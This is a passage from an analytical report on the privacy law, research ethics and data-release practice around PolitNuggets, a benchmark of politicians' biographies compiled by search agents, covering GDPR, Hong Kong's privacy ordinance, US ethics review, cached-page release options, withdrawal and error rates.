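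The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the companies by 15 votes to 2. It accepted that journalists might need to collect large amounts of tax data, but found that this did not create a public interest in publishing it all in bulk without analysis. The ruling allows countries to restrict such publication but does not require them to. A list of 400 politicians' careers is also much easier to defend than a list of 1.2 million people's incomes. The text-message service is the closer comparison for search agents, since both take a name and return facts that someone would otherwise have had to find themselves.

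### What the GDPR asks of a benchmark

The most relevant guidance is *Guidelines 1/2026 on processing of personal data for scientific research purposes*, an April 2026 draft from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators. Under the draft, the controller of a research project is usually the university rather than the individual researcher.

It is unclear whether the GDPR applies to Zhu's university in Hong Kong. The law covers organisations outside the EU if they offer goods or services to people there or monitor their behaviour there, and compiling a former minister's career may not count as monitoring. The GDPR clearly applies to a European university that downloads PolitNuggets.

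#### A legal basis

Consent is one of six legal bases for using personal data, but a benchmark that relied on it would have to leave out every politician who refused. European universities can often rely on a public-interest task that their country's law gives them. The EDPB does not accept tasks set by foreign law, so a university in Hong Kong would probably have to rely on legitimate interest, which requires weighing the value of the research against its effects on the people in the data. The EDPB gives genuine research considerable weight, which should be enough to justify including a minister's posts and dates. The case for naming the minister's children is much weaker because they have no public role.

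#### Party membership and other protected data

The GDPR prohibits using data that reveals political opinions, religion, health or sexual orientation, among other things, unless an exception applies. Party membership reveals political opinions, and it is one of the four types of fact that PolitNuggets scores.

One exception covers data that the person has "manifestly made public". The EDPB requires a clear, deliberate act that opens the information to the general public. It gives an example close to PolitNuggets, in which political scientists may study opinions that politicians have expressed on social media or in the press. But the exception has two limits that matter here:

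- The person must have made the information public. If a friend posts a photograph that reveals someone's religion, the exception does not apply.
- Publishing one sensitive fact does not open up others of the same kind. A politician who campaigns for a party has not thereby published every political opinion they have ever held.

Erik Solheim led Norway's Socialist Left Party for ten years, which plainly meets the test. Ordinary party membership meets it if the politician announced it, but probably not if a newspaper found the name on an old membership list. The passages that Zhu's agent saved would often show how the membership became known, so a designer could check before scoring the fact. A spouse's name can also be sensitive, as in the Lithuanian case, and the politician's public career does not mean the spouse made anything public.

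Some countries allow research on sensitive data without consent if the researchers take precautions. Section 27 of Germany's Federal Data Protection Act does so, but researchers who rely on it may publish personal data only if the person consents or if publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary history. A study of how ministers awarded contracts could meet the second condition more easily than a dataset used to score language models.

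#### Notice

When a controller gets personal data from a source other than the person it describes, it must tell that person who is using the data and why, normally within a month, or sooner if it passes the data to others before then. Researchers can skip individual notices if these would take disproportionate effort, but the EDPB wants them to use this exception sparingly and, when they do, to inform people publicly, for example on a website. It accepts that the effort may be disproportionate when there are very many people, contact details are hard to find, or the data is old, for example more than ten years.

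Researchers could write to most of the 400 politicians, because sitting members of Congress publish office addresses, as do the current employers of many former ministers. Tracing every bystander on the saved pages would be infeasible, so a public notice would have to suffice for them. Researchers may also skip notices that would seriously impair the study. Notifying the politicians is unlikely to do so here, because the agents have already saved their pages and a politician who learned of the benchmark could not change the saved copies.

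#### Erasure and objection

A person may object to the use of their data or ask the controller to erase it. Researchers can refuse erasure if it would make the research impossible or seriously impair it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) sets a high threshold for refusal and says that removing one person from a large dataset may do little harm to the research. In its example of a justified refusal, a developer wants a former first name removed from a software project's history, but the researchers are studying who wrote the software at each point in time.

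Removing a politician from PolitNuggets would seldom matter much. If an agent's average F1 covers 189 politicians, removing one on whom it scored 0.4 above the average would lower that average by about 0.002. Comparisons between agents would still be fair if the designer recalculated every agent's score on the remaining politicians. A removal request from a politician's relative would be even harder to refuse than one from the politician.

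#### Research and expression exemptions

The GDPR's research provisions relax some duties only if researchers protect the people in their data. Researchers should remove identities if the research can do without them, and the EDPB suggests secure access and contractual limits on reuse. The EDPB says publishing directly identifiable data is normally appropriate only in certain fields, such as political science, where the data may cover politicians and other public figures. This is good support for PolitNuggets' choice of subjects, but not for publishing their relatives' names. The EDPB separately tells researchers to consider effects on family members.

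The law also requires each country to reconcile data protection with freedom of expression, including academic expression. The exemptions for such expression vary, so a dataset that one country treats as academic expression may have to meet the ordinary rules in another. Relying on these exemptions for bulk data is risky, since the newspaper in *Satakunnan* could not use press freedom to justify its whole database.

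### Scraping guidance and proposed amendments

In July 2026, the EDPB also published draft guidance on collecting web pages automatically, *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), and took comments on it until 30 October. The draft concerns data for training generative AI, so it does not directly cover a benchmark used only for testing. It would become relevant if a company trained a model on PolitNuggets' saved pages. Sidley's *What Do the European Data Protection Board’s Web Scraping Guidelines Mean* (2026) points out that the draft applies to anyone who reuses a dataset scraped by others, so the company could not leave compliance to Zhu.

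According to Reed Smith's *EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, accidentally collecting sensitive data is not automatically unlawful under the draft guidelines if the developer can show concrete safeguards. Filters and opt-outs strengthen the developer's case. These rules would help if a saved news page happened to mention someone's illness, but they would help much less with party membership, which PolitNuggets collects on purpose.

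In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending the GDPR as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. The proposal would define scientific research, make it easier to rely on legitimate interest when developing AI, and exempt some sensitive data that remains in AI datasets despite efforts to keep it out. The exemption would not cover a benchmark in which agents are told to find party memberships, because that data is collected deliberately. In April 2026, the European Data Protection Board was still citing the changes as a proposal.

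### Hong Kong's privacy law

Hong Kong's Personal Data (Privacy) Ordinance applies more directly to Zhu, and it has no blanket exemption for public information either. Its third principle forbids using personal data for a new purpose without the person's consent. In 2013, the Privacy Commissioner used this principle against Do No Evil, a smartphone app that let people search publicly available court, bankruptcy and company records by name. The Commissioner found that collecting the records in one searchable app went beyond the purposes for which the authorities had released them, and the company behind the app stopped the service.

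A government publishes a minister's biography so that people know who is in charge, and research on political careers is close to that purpose. Testing search agents is less closely related to a newspaper's purpose in listing the minister's children. The Ordinance exempts research from the third principle only if the published results do not identify anyone. PolitNuggets identifies everyone it covers, so Zhu would have to argue that its use of the data is close enough to the purpose for which the data was published.

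Hong Kong made doxxing a specific crime in 2021, after people posted the personal details of police officers, officials and protesters during the unrest of 2019. It is an offence to disclose someone's personal data without consent while intending to harm that person or their family, or being reckless about whether harm results. Harm includes harassment, threats and psychological injury. The maximum penalty is two years in prison, or five if the harm occurs. The Privacy Commissioner can order websites to remove the material.

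Ordinary academic publication falls well short of this offence. But researchers could be considered reckless if they kept the names of a politician's children online after the politician warned them that someone was threatening the family.

### Why US ethics review may never begin

The Common Rule, the main set of US rules for research on people, applies to federally funded research, although many universities apply it more widely. It requires an ethics board, or IRB, to review much of this research. But a study of existing information counts as research on people only if the information is private and identifiable, so a study of openly published pages usually falls outside the rule. The rule also exempts the reuse of identifiable data that is publicly available, and it excludes biographies and journalism that focus on specific individuals.

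A US team could collect the names of ministers' children from newspapers without an ethics board considering it. A European team doing the same work would need a legal basis and would probably have to notify the people whose data it collected. The US team's report that it needed no review would show only how the rules classify its sources, not whether the dataset could hurt anyone.

Even a full review might miss the danger Zhu identifies. Under the Common Rule, boards should not count the possible long-range effects of applying a study's findings among its risks. A board could therefore examine what a dataset exposes about its subjects without considering whether somebody might later use the published method on a private person.

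The Harvard case shows that approval is no guarantee either. The university's institutional review board (IRB) had reviewed the Facebook project, but Zimmer could not find out whether its members had understood that student assistants could see profiles hidden from outsiders. Matthew Salganik's textbook *Bit By Bit* treats IRB approval as a minimum standard, under the heading "The IRB is a floor, not a ceiling".

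Iqbal, Tyson and Castro (2024), in *How Similar Are Elected Politicians and Their Constituents*, compared 5.6 million tweets by US and British legislators with 21.8 million posts on Nextdoor, a social network for neighbours. They described both datasets as public, which is doubtful for Nextdoor because it admits only people who have confirmed their address. But they took more precautions than public data would require. They obtained ethics approval, anonymised the data, analysed it by constituency and did not redistribute the Nextdoor posts. They could use anonymised, constituency-level data because their question was about constituencies rather than individuals, whereas removing politicians' names from PolitNuggets would make its task impossible.

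### What research bodies ask

Research associations and conferences address some of the questions that the Common Rule leaves out. In *Internet Research: Ethical Guidelines 3.0* (2020), the Association of Internet Researchers asks researchers to reconsider ethics at every stage, from design to publication, because an act that is harmless at one stage may cause harm at another. For example, reading a news page about a minister's family hardly affects them, but compiling a file on hundreds of such families might. In earlier guidance, the association also said that researchers owe more protection to more vulnerable people, which would entitle a politician's child to more protection than the politician.

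Two conference checklists are more specific:

| Question | ACL, a language-technology association | NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference |
|---|---|---|
| Could the work cause harm? | Asks for a discussion of potential risks | Asks about negative social effects and safeguards for assets with a high risk of misuse |
| Does the data identify people? | Asks how the researchers checked for names and protected the people | Its code of ethics asks them to minimise identifying information unless people consent |
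| Did the people agree? | Asks how researchers obtained consent | Its code asks for explicit consent or an explanation of its absence |
| Did a board review the work? | Asks about approval where relevant | Asks about approval for research on human subjects |

Researchers must explain their choices when they answer these checklist questions, but their answers don't have to meet a common standard. An author can report that a dataset names people, give a reason and still publish.

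Zhu addresses risk well by warning about misuse and errors. He also took care with the four student annotators, who received HK$70 an hour and a written explanation of how the researchers would use their labels. The ethics and risk statements do not mention a similar notice to the politicians or their relatives, a way for them to object, or an ethics review.

Zhu relies on his statement that he does not intentionally disclose anything private that was not already public. This offers some protection because it rules out leaked databases. But it applies to each fact separately, while the benchmark's purpose is to combine facts. Solheim's published record contains his date of birth, his mother's name and his first school. All three were already on public pages, and together they answer three common security questions. A reader could also compare the dates of marriages, jobs and party posts across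 a record and infer something that no page had stated, as an agent did when it uncovered a volunteer's affair.

The statement therefore does not establish whether a completed record reveals more than its sources did. Zhu could have checked this with the annotators who had already re-judged the scores of 40 randomly chosen officials. They could have read those officials' completed records, noted anything sensitive they could infer, and checked whether any source stated it. At half an hour per record, this would have taken only 20 hours and cost HK$1,400, or about $180. If the annotators had found sensitive inferences that no source stated, Zhu could have removed the facts that made them possible before releasing all 400 records.

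## Publishing, correcting and withdrawing cached pages

The cached pages that Zhu published with PolitNuggets let other researchers check a fact or reproduce a score after the original web pages change or disappear. The cached copies also preserve every name and telephone number that was on those pages when the agents read them.

### Why scores depend on saved pages

BrowseComp, a benchmark of 1,266 hard questions for search agents, came with answers but no list of the pages that supported them. Chen, Ma and colleagues (2025) rebuilt it as *BrowseComp-Plus*, which uses a fixed collection of saved pages. They asked a language model to find supporting pages and got usable replies for 1,142 questions. They dropped 137 of these questions (12%) because, for each one, they could not save every page the model cited. The model had made up some of the addresses, so real pages disappear less often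 than this figure suggests.

An agent's score also depends on the search engine it uses. GPT-5 answered 55.9% of the questions correctly with an older keyword search and 70.1% with a newer method that compares meanings, although both searched the same 100,195 pages. If a commercial search engine changed its rankings between two tests, an agent's score could therefore change even if the agent and the web stayed the same.

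Researchers still use the fixed collection. *CORE*, a November 2026 paper, tests search agents on the same pages and all 830 questions that passed human checks in 2025.

### What Zhu published

Besides the agent's code, Zhu released three sets of files:

- the reference facts about all 400 politicians, with a record of which ones Wikipedia already covered
- the raw web pages that the agents retrieved
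- a reading package made from those pages, which lets models write biographies without searching, either from selected passages or from full pages

Other researchers can use these files to recheck Zhu's scores or to test how well a new model reads. They can't fully test how well a new agent searches, because the files contain only what earlier agents retrieved. Even with a search engine built for the saved pages, a better agent couldn't find anything that all the earlier ones had missed. Chen, Ma and colleagues made their collection more like the real web by adding an average of 76 distracting pages per question.

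### Six forms of release

A designer can let others check a benchmark without publishing whole pages. The table lists six forms of release, roughly from least to most revealing. A fingerprint is a short code that a program calculates from a text. A gated release is open only to people who identify themselves and accept conditions.

| Form of release | What other researchers can do | Who is exposed |
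|---|---|---|
| Links only | Check a fact while the page is online | People in the reference facts, and people on the linked pages until the websites remove them |
| Links with fingerprints | Also tell whether a page has changed | The same people |
| Short evidence extracts | Check a fact against its source after the page has gone | The subject, and anyone named in the same sentences |
| Search service over a closed collection | Test new agents on the same pages with the same rankings | Everyone on the pages, to any user who searches for them |
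| Gated full pages | Repeat any test that uses the saved text, and see what an agent overlooked | Everyone on the pages, to approved users |
| Open full pages | The same, without asking permission | Everyone on the pages, to anybody |

All six forms still expose the people mentioned in the reference facts. For example, if those facts name a minister's children, publishing links instead of pages does not protect the children.

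#### Links and fingerprints

Publishing links instead of cached pages leaves control with the original website. If a newspaper deletes an article about a minister's daughter, the link stops working for everyone. For years, researchers who studied Twitter, now X, took a similar approach by sharing tweet ID numbers instead of text. Anyone who wanted the data had to fetch the tweets again, and deleted tweets were missing. This protected people who changed their minds about a tweet, but later teams had less data than the first. The method also depended on the platform, which ended its free access for academics in 2023.

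News links have a similar weakness. When a link is dead, readers can often find a saved copy of the page in the Internet Archive. But a 2026 Nieman Lab analysis, cited in Techdirt's *Internet archive stories*, found that more than 340 local news sites in the United States were limiting the archive's access. Local papers are a natural source for little-known facts about the members of Congress in Zhu's sample.

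If a reader finds another copy of a page, a matching fingerprint confirms that it has the same text the agent read, because changing even one letter produces a different fingerprint. However, the fingerprint doesn't show what changed, and if the program calculates it from the whole page, a new advertisement will alter it. Designers should therefore calculate it from the article's text alone. They should never publish the fingerprint of something as short as a telephone number, because anyone could calculate the fingerprints of all possible numbers and look for a match.

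#### Extracts

A short extract keeps the evidence for a fact and leaves out most of the page. Chen, Ma and colleagues had annotators mark the words that supported each part of an answer, during checks that took 14 students more than 400 hours. Finding such extracts would have taken Zhu much less work because his agents had already saved the relevant passages.

However, an extract can mislead. If an agent saves the sentence announcing a minister's appointment but not the next sentence, which says parliament rejected it, the extract appears to prove a false claim. A source record can reduce this risk. Xie and colleagues, for example, note whether the sources for an answer agree, disagree or amount to a single independent view. Readers can then see which facts rest on one page.

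#### A search service over a closed collection

DeepResearchGym (Ning, Coelho and colleagues, 2025) is a free search service over two large collections of saved web pages, ClueWeb22 and FineWeb. An agent can send a query and get the same ranked list on every run, or send a web address and get the page's text as it was when a crawler saved it.

For privacy, the main advantage of a service that supplies cached pages is that its operator can remove a page for every user at once. DeepResearchGym gives up part of this advantage by letting users download the collections and run the service themselves. It also returns a page's old text after the original has gone, which works against anyone who has persuaded a website to delete something.

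The service does not record queries unless users agree. This protects researchers, but it would also keep the operator from noticing someone searching for a former partner's name. A service built on biographies would need either query records or a filter that accepts only searches related to the listed officials.

#### Gated pages

ClueWeb22 contains ten billion web pages, and Carnegie Mellon University licenses it for research only. *ClueWeb22* (2022) says the university licenses and distributes it in much the same way as earlier collections. Under the terms in Lemur Project's *The ClueWeb22 Dataset*, an authorised signatory must accept an agreement for the organisation, and each person who will use the data must sign a separate one. Approval takes two to four weeks. A licensed team can download the text of the 200 million most prominent pages for free, while two billion pages with their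 original code cost $4,985 on disk. The Lemur Project refuses nearly all requests to change the agreements' wording, which keeps administrative costs low.

Researchers can use FineWeb without the paperwork that ClueWeb22 requires, and users of DeepResearchGym can search it immediately. That paperwork therefore does little to protect a person who appears in both collections.

NIST, the US standards agency, supplies text collections to researchers who sign an agreement to use the documents for research but not for their "informational content". This condition would suit biographies well. A researcher could test whether an agent finds a minister's former employer, but could not use the collection to investigate the minister. NIST also forbids users to pass the documents on, including in coursework or a public demonstration. It would struggle to detect a user who broke these rules in private,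 but it would have a signed record that the user had agreed to them.

### Personal data in a dataset of links

CommonPool, released in 2023, is a table of 12.8 billion links to images, each listed with the text that accompanied the image. Researchers use it to train AI models on images and text. Its creators supplied a program that downloads the images from the original websites, rather than publishing copies. They also ran a face detector so that the program would blur faces by default.

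Hong, Hutson and colleagues (2025), in *A Common Pool of Privacy Problems*, examined what the links led to and found credit card and passport numbers. They estimated that at least 136,000 of the images were of résumés. That is only about one image in 94,000, but a résumé usually gives a stranger someone's contact details and career on one page. The researchers also estimated that the detector had missed faces in at least 100 million images.

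The creators published the positions of all the faces they had detected so that the program could blur them, but a user could switch the blurring off and use those positions to extract the faces. A benchmark designer would make the same mistake by publishing a list of what was removed from each page, and where, while the original pages were still online.

CommonPool's creators had admitted that sensitive data was "highly likely" to be in the dataset. Hugging Face, which hosts the dataset, offers a tool for people to find and remove their own data, but people use it only if they suspect they are in the dataset, and few have reason to. By the time of the study, Hugging Face had counted 2.2 million downloads of CommonPool and its related datasets.

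LAION-5B, the similar dataset of links in the Hamburg copyright case, shows how a dataset's creators and the websites it links to can each leave removal to the other. Someone found their own medical records through it and asked for them to be removed. One of its creators replied that the website was responsible, because the dataset's creators "are not hosting any of these images". Only the website could delete the image, but LAION could have deleted the link that led people assembling training data to it.

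PolitNuggets is far smaller and covers officials, so its pages probably contain a lower share of private documents. The dataset still includes whatever else was on the pages the agents opened. A designer can also check a small dataset much more thoroughly. At roughly 250 words a minute, reading every full page retrieved for the 400 politicians would take about 6,000 hours, while reading only the saved passages would take about 600.

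### A release procedure

The following steps apply to a benchmark with saved pages about officials. Suppose an agent has saved a local newspaper's report on the appointment of Marta Klein, the invented deputy minister from an earlier section. The report names her husband and son and gives a party organiser's mobile number, and 30 readers have commented under their own names.

1. Drop the pages that support no scored fact. If the test needs distracting pages, use ones about institutions or other officials. In BrowseComp-Plus, the 830 questions have about 6 evidence pages each, so at least 94% of the collection is there mainly to make searching harder, and people on those pages gain nothing from being included.
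2. Cut each remaining page to the evidence. From the report on Klein, keep the sentence that says she took office in March 2015, plus enough context to show that it is about her and that nobody reversed the appointment.
3. Scan what is left for telephone numbers, email addresses, home addresses and the names of bystanders. Have a person read a random sample to estimate how much the scan missed.
4. Document the release. Record when the agent saved each page, which search service it used, what the designer removed and how dates work. Many entries in the published record on Erik Solheim run from January of one year to December of another, probably because the sources gave only years, and a reader could take those months as facts.
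5. Choose the form of access. Extracts about an official's public role can usually be open. Full pages should stay behind a gate or a search service, which also reduces the copyright risk.
6. Name a contact. Use an address that several people read, because a doctoral student's university account may close soon after the paper appears.
7. Handle removal requests. Hide the disputed item while checking it, then delete it from every file. In PolitNuggets, a child's name could appear in the reference facts, the raw pages and both parts of the reading package. Where data-protection law gives the person a right to erasure, the designer must also meet its deadline.
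8. Issue a numbered version after each set of corrections, and recalculate the published scores. Take the old version offline, including any copy in the hosting site's history of changes.
9. Set an end date for the full pages, and extend it only if researchers still need them. Since researchers were still using BrowseComp-Plus 15 months after its release, a single year would probably be too short.

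Cutting comes before scanning because it also removes information that a scanner would miss. Suppose the saved pages contain 2,000 private telephone numbers and a scanner finds 95% of them. Scanning alone would leave 100 numbers in the release. If cutting first removed 90% of the numbers, the same scanner would leave about ten.

People need a way to find out whether they are in the dataset, but a public search tool can create its own privacy risk. LAION-5B's creators offered one so that people could find images of themselves, and Hong and colleagues point out that strangers could use it to gather information about someone else. A benchmark can safely publish its list of officials, but bystanders should be able to ask the contact privately whether they are included, and the contact should ask for no more proof of identity than necessary.

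A benchmark's public log of removals needs similar care and should give only item numbers and a general reason, such as "bystander". A list of people who wanted their names removed would tell readers whom to look up. Common Crawl, a non-profit that gives away copies of billions of web pages, publishes the legal opt-out requests it gets from publishers, but listing a newspaper's website does the newspaper no harm. Common Crawl (2025) explained that many people using its data did not know about these requests. According to its *Q2 2026 Update* (2026), it was still refining the list.

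### Why withdrawal cannot recall copies

Taking a dataset offline stops new downloads from that site, but people who already have the data can still keep it, share it or train a model on it, as they did with Microsoft's celebrity photographs.

LAION-5B went offline in December 2023 after a researcher found links to child sexual abuse material in it. Its developers released a version without the detected links in August 2024. Before the withdrawal, companies had trained image generators, including Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, on parts of the dataset. The correction did not change those models or CommonPool, a dataset that overlaps substantially with LAION-5B and had been available for months before the withdrawal.

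Common Crawl has had trouble removing pages even from its own archive. In November 2025, *The Atlantic* reported that the organisation had misled publishers who asked it to remove their articles. According to PPC Land's *Common Crawl supplies paywalled content to AI companies despite publisher objections*, Common Crawl's lawyer wrote in December 2024 that the organisation had removed about half of one group's content. Other publishers heard that the work was 50%, then 70%, then 80% complete. The *Atlantic* reporter still found many of the articles, and the storage system's records suggested that nobody had modified a content file since 2016.

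Common Crawl's executive director, Skrenta, denied lying to publishers. In *Setting the Record Straight*, Skrenta (2025) explained that the organisation cannot edit its archive files after publication without breaking their integrity. Instead, it leaves the affected addresses out of later crawls and hides them in its public search tools. This explanation is consistent with the unchanged files but harder to reconcile with the lawyer's letter, unless "removed" meant "hidden".

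Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reports that in April 2026 an association of newspapers and magazines wrote on behalf of 20 publishers, urging Common Crawl to honour their removal requests. Tobitt's *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive* (2026) reports that a second trade body sent a cease-and-desist letter in June, and that its lawyers were considering whether Common Crawl's statements amounted to misrepresentation.

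A politician's sister who found her name in a benchmark would not have the lawyers and trade associations that these publishers have, so the designer should make deletion easy from the start. Saving each page as a separate file would let the designer delete one without damaging the others. PolitNuggets is small enough to store this way, and its designer could also rebuild all its files after each removal. Rebuilding would be far more expensive for Common Crawl's archive of many petabytes.

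The form of release determines how much a later withdrawal can achieve. After an open release, the designer has no list of who took a copy. With a gated release, the designer can demand that every user delete their copy, though some may not comply. A search service leaves the fewest complete copies if it limits how many pages each user can fetch. Even then, a profile built from a page can remain after the page is withdrawn, as Chen and colleagues found with deleted social media posts.

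### False facts about real people

Zhu checked 2,243 PolitNuggets facts about 100 randomly chosen officials and found that 82 of the facts (3.66%) were false. At that rate, 10,000 published facts would include about 366 false ones about real people. Deleting the 82 would still leave about 284 false facts among the roughly 7,750 unchecked ones.

If each fact had the same independent chance of being false, a record with 25 facts would have a 61% chance of containing at least one error, and about 240 of the 400 records would contain one. The errors probably cluster, because confusing two people with the same name can add several false facts to a record. Fewer politicians would then be affected, but some of their records would be badly wrong.

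The audit could have missed errors because Zhu used Exa's search service, which had also supplied some of the pages that the agents read. A mistake on one of those pages could have passed the check. The audit could also have counted true facts as false if the search service did not find the only page with evidence for them. The rate doesn't show how serious the errors were, since giving the wrong month for a committee post counts the same as naming the wrong child.

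Saved sources are most useful when an agent has misread a page. The published reference facts on Solheim list him as leader of Norway's Socialist Left Party from April 1987 but as a member only from October 1989, the month he entered parliament. An agent may have read a page about his time in parliament and mistaken the start of his term for the date he joined the party. A reader with the saved passage could quickly check whether this happened.

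Checking every fact this way would be affordable. At two minutes each, checking 10,000 facts would take about 333 hours and cost roughly $3,000 at the wage Zhu paid his annotators, less than he spent on outside services. Without such a check, the saved pages help only readers who already doubt a fact. Someone who copies a biography from the dataset into another database will probably omit the sources.

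Saved pages help much less when the page itself is wrong or is about a different person with the same name. They can even preserve an error after the publisher has corrected it. Suppose a newspaper reports that a minister resigned over a bribe, then corrects the story the next day to say that the reason was illness. An agent that saved the first version would have a source that supports the false claim. Before releasing a new version of the benchmark, the designer could compare the fingerprints of the live articles with those of the saved ones and recheck any fact whose source had changed.

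Other facts become false over time. Ten of the 36 reference facts about Solheim end in "Present", including a job as senior adviser at the World Resources Institute. The agent's biography, which the judging model rated as fully supported, gives that job and two others an end date of December 2023. "As of November 2025" would be safer than "Present" because it would still be true after he left.

A correction should also replace the old fact. Murshed tested two language models by giving them a current fact together with outdated versions of it, all without dates. Compared with when they had only the current fact, accuracy was 30 percentage points lower for one model and 66 points lower for the other. If a designer added a corrected date to a politician's record but left the wrong one in place, an AI system reading the record might still repeat the error.

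The person described is often best able to catch errors that the saved pages don't reveal. A politician would immediately notice if their record included a namesake's bankruptcy or listed a job that ended years ago as current. Zhu could have sent each living politician their record before publication and given them a month to reply. The designer would still need to check the replies against evidence, since a politician might call an embarrassing but accurate fact an error.
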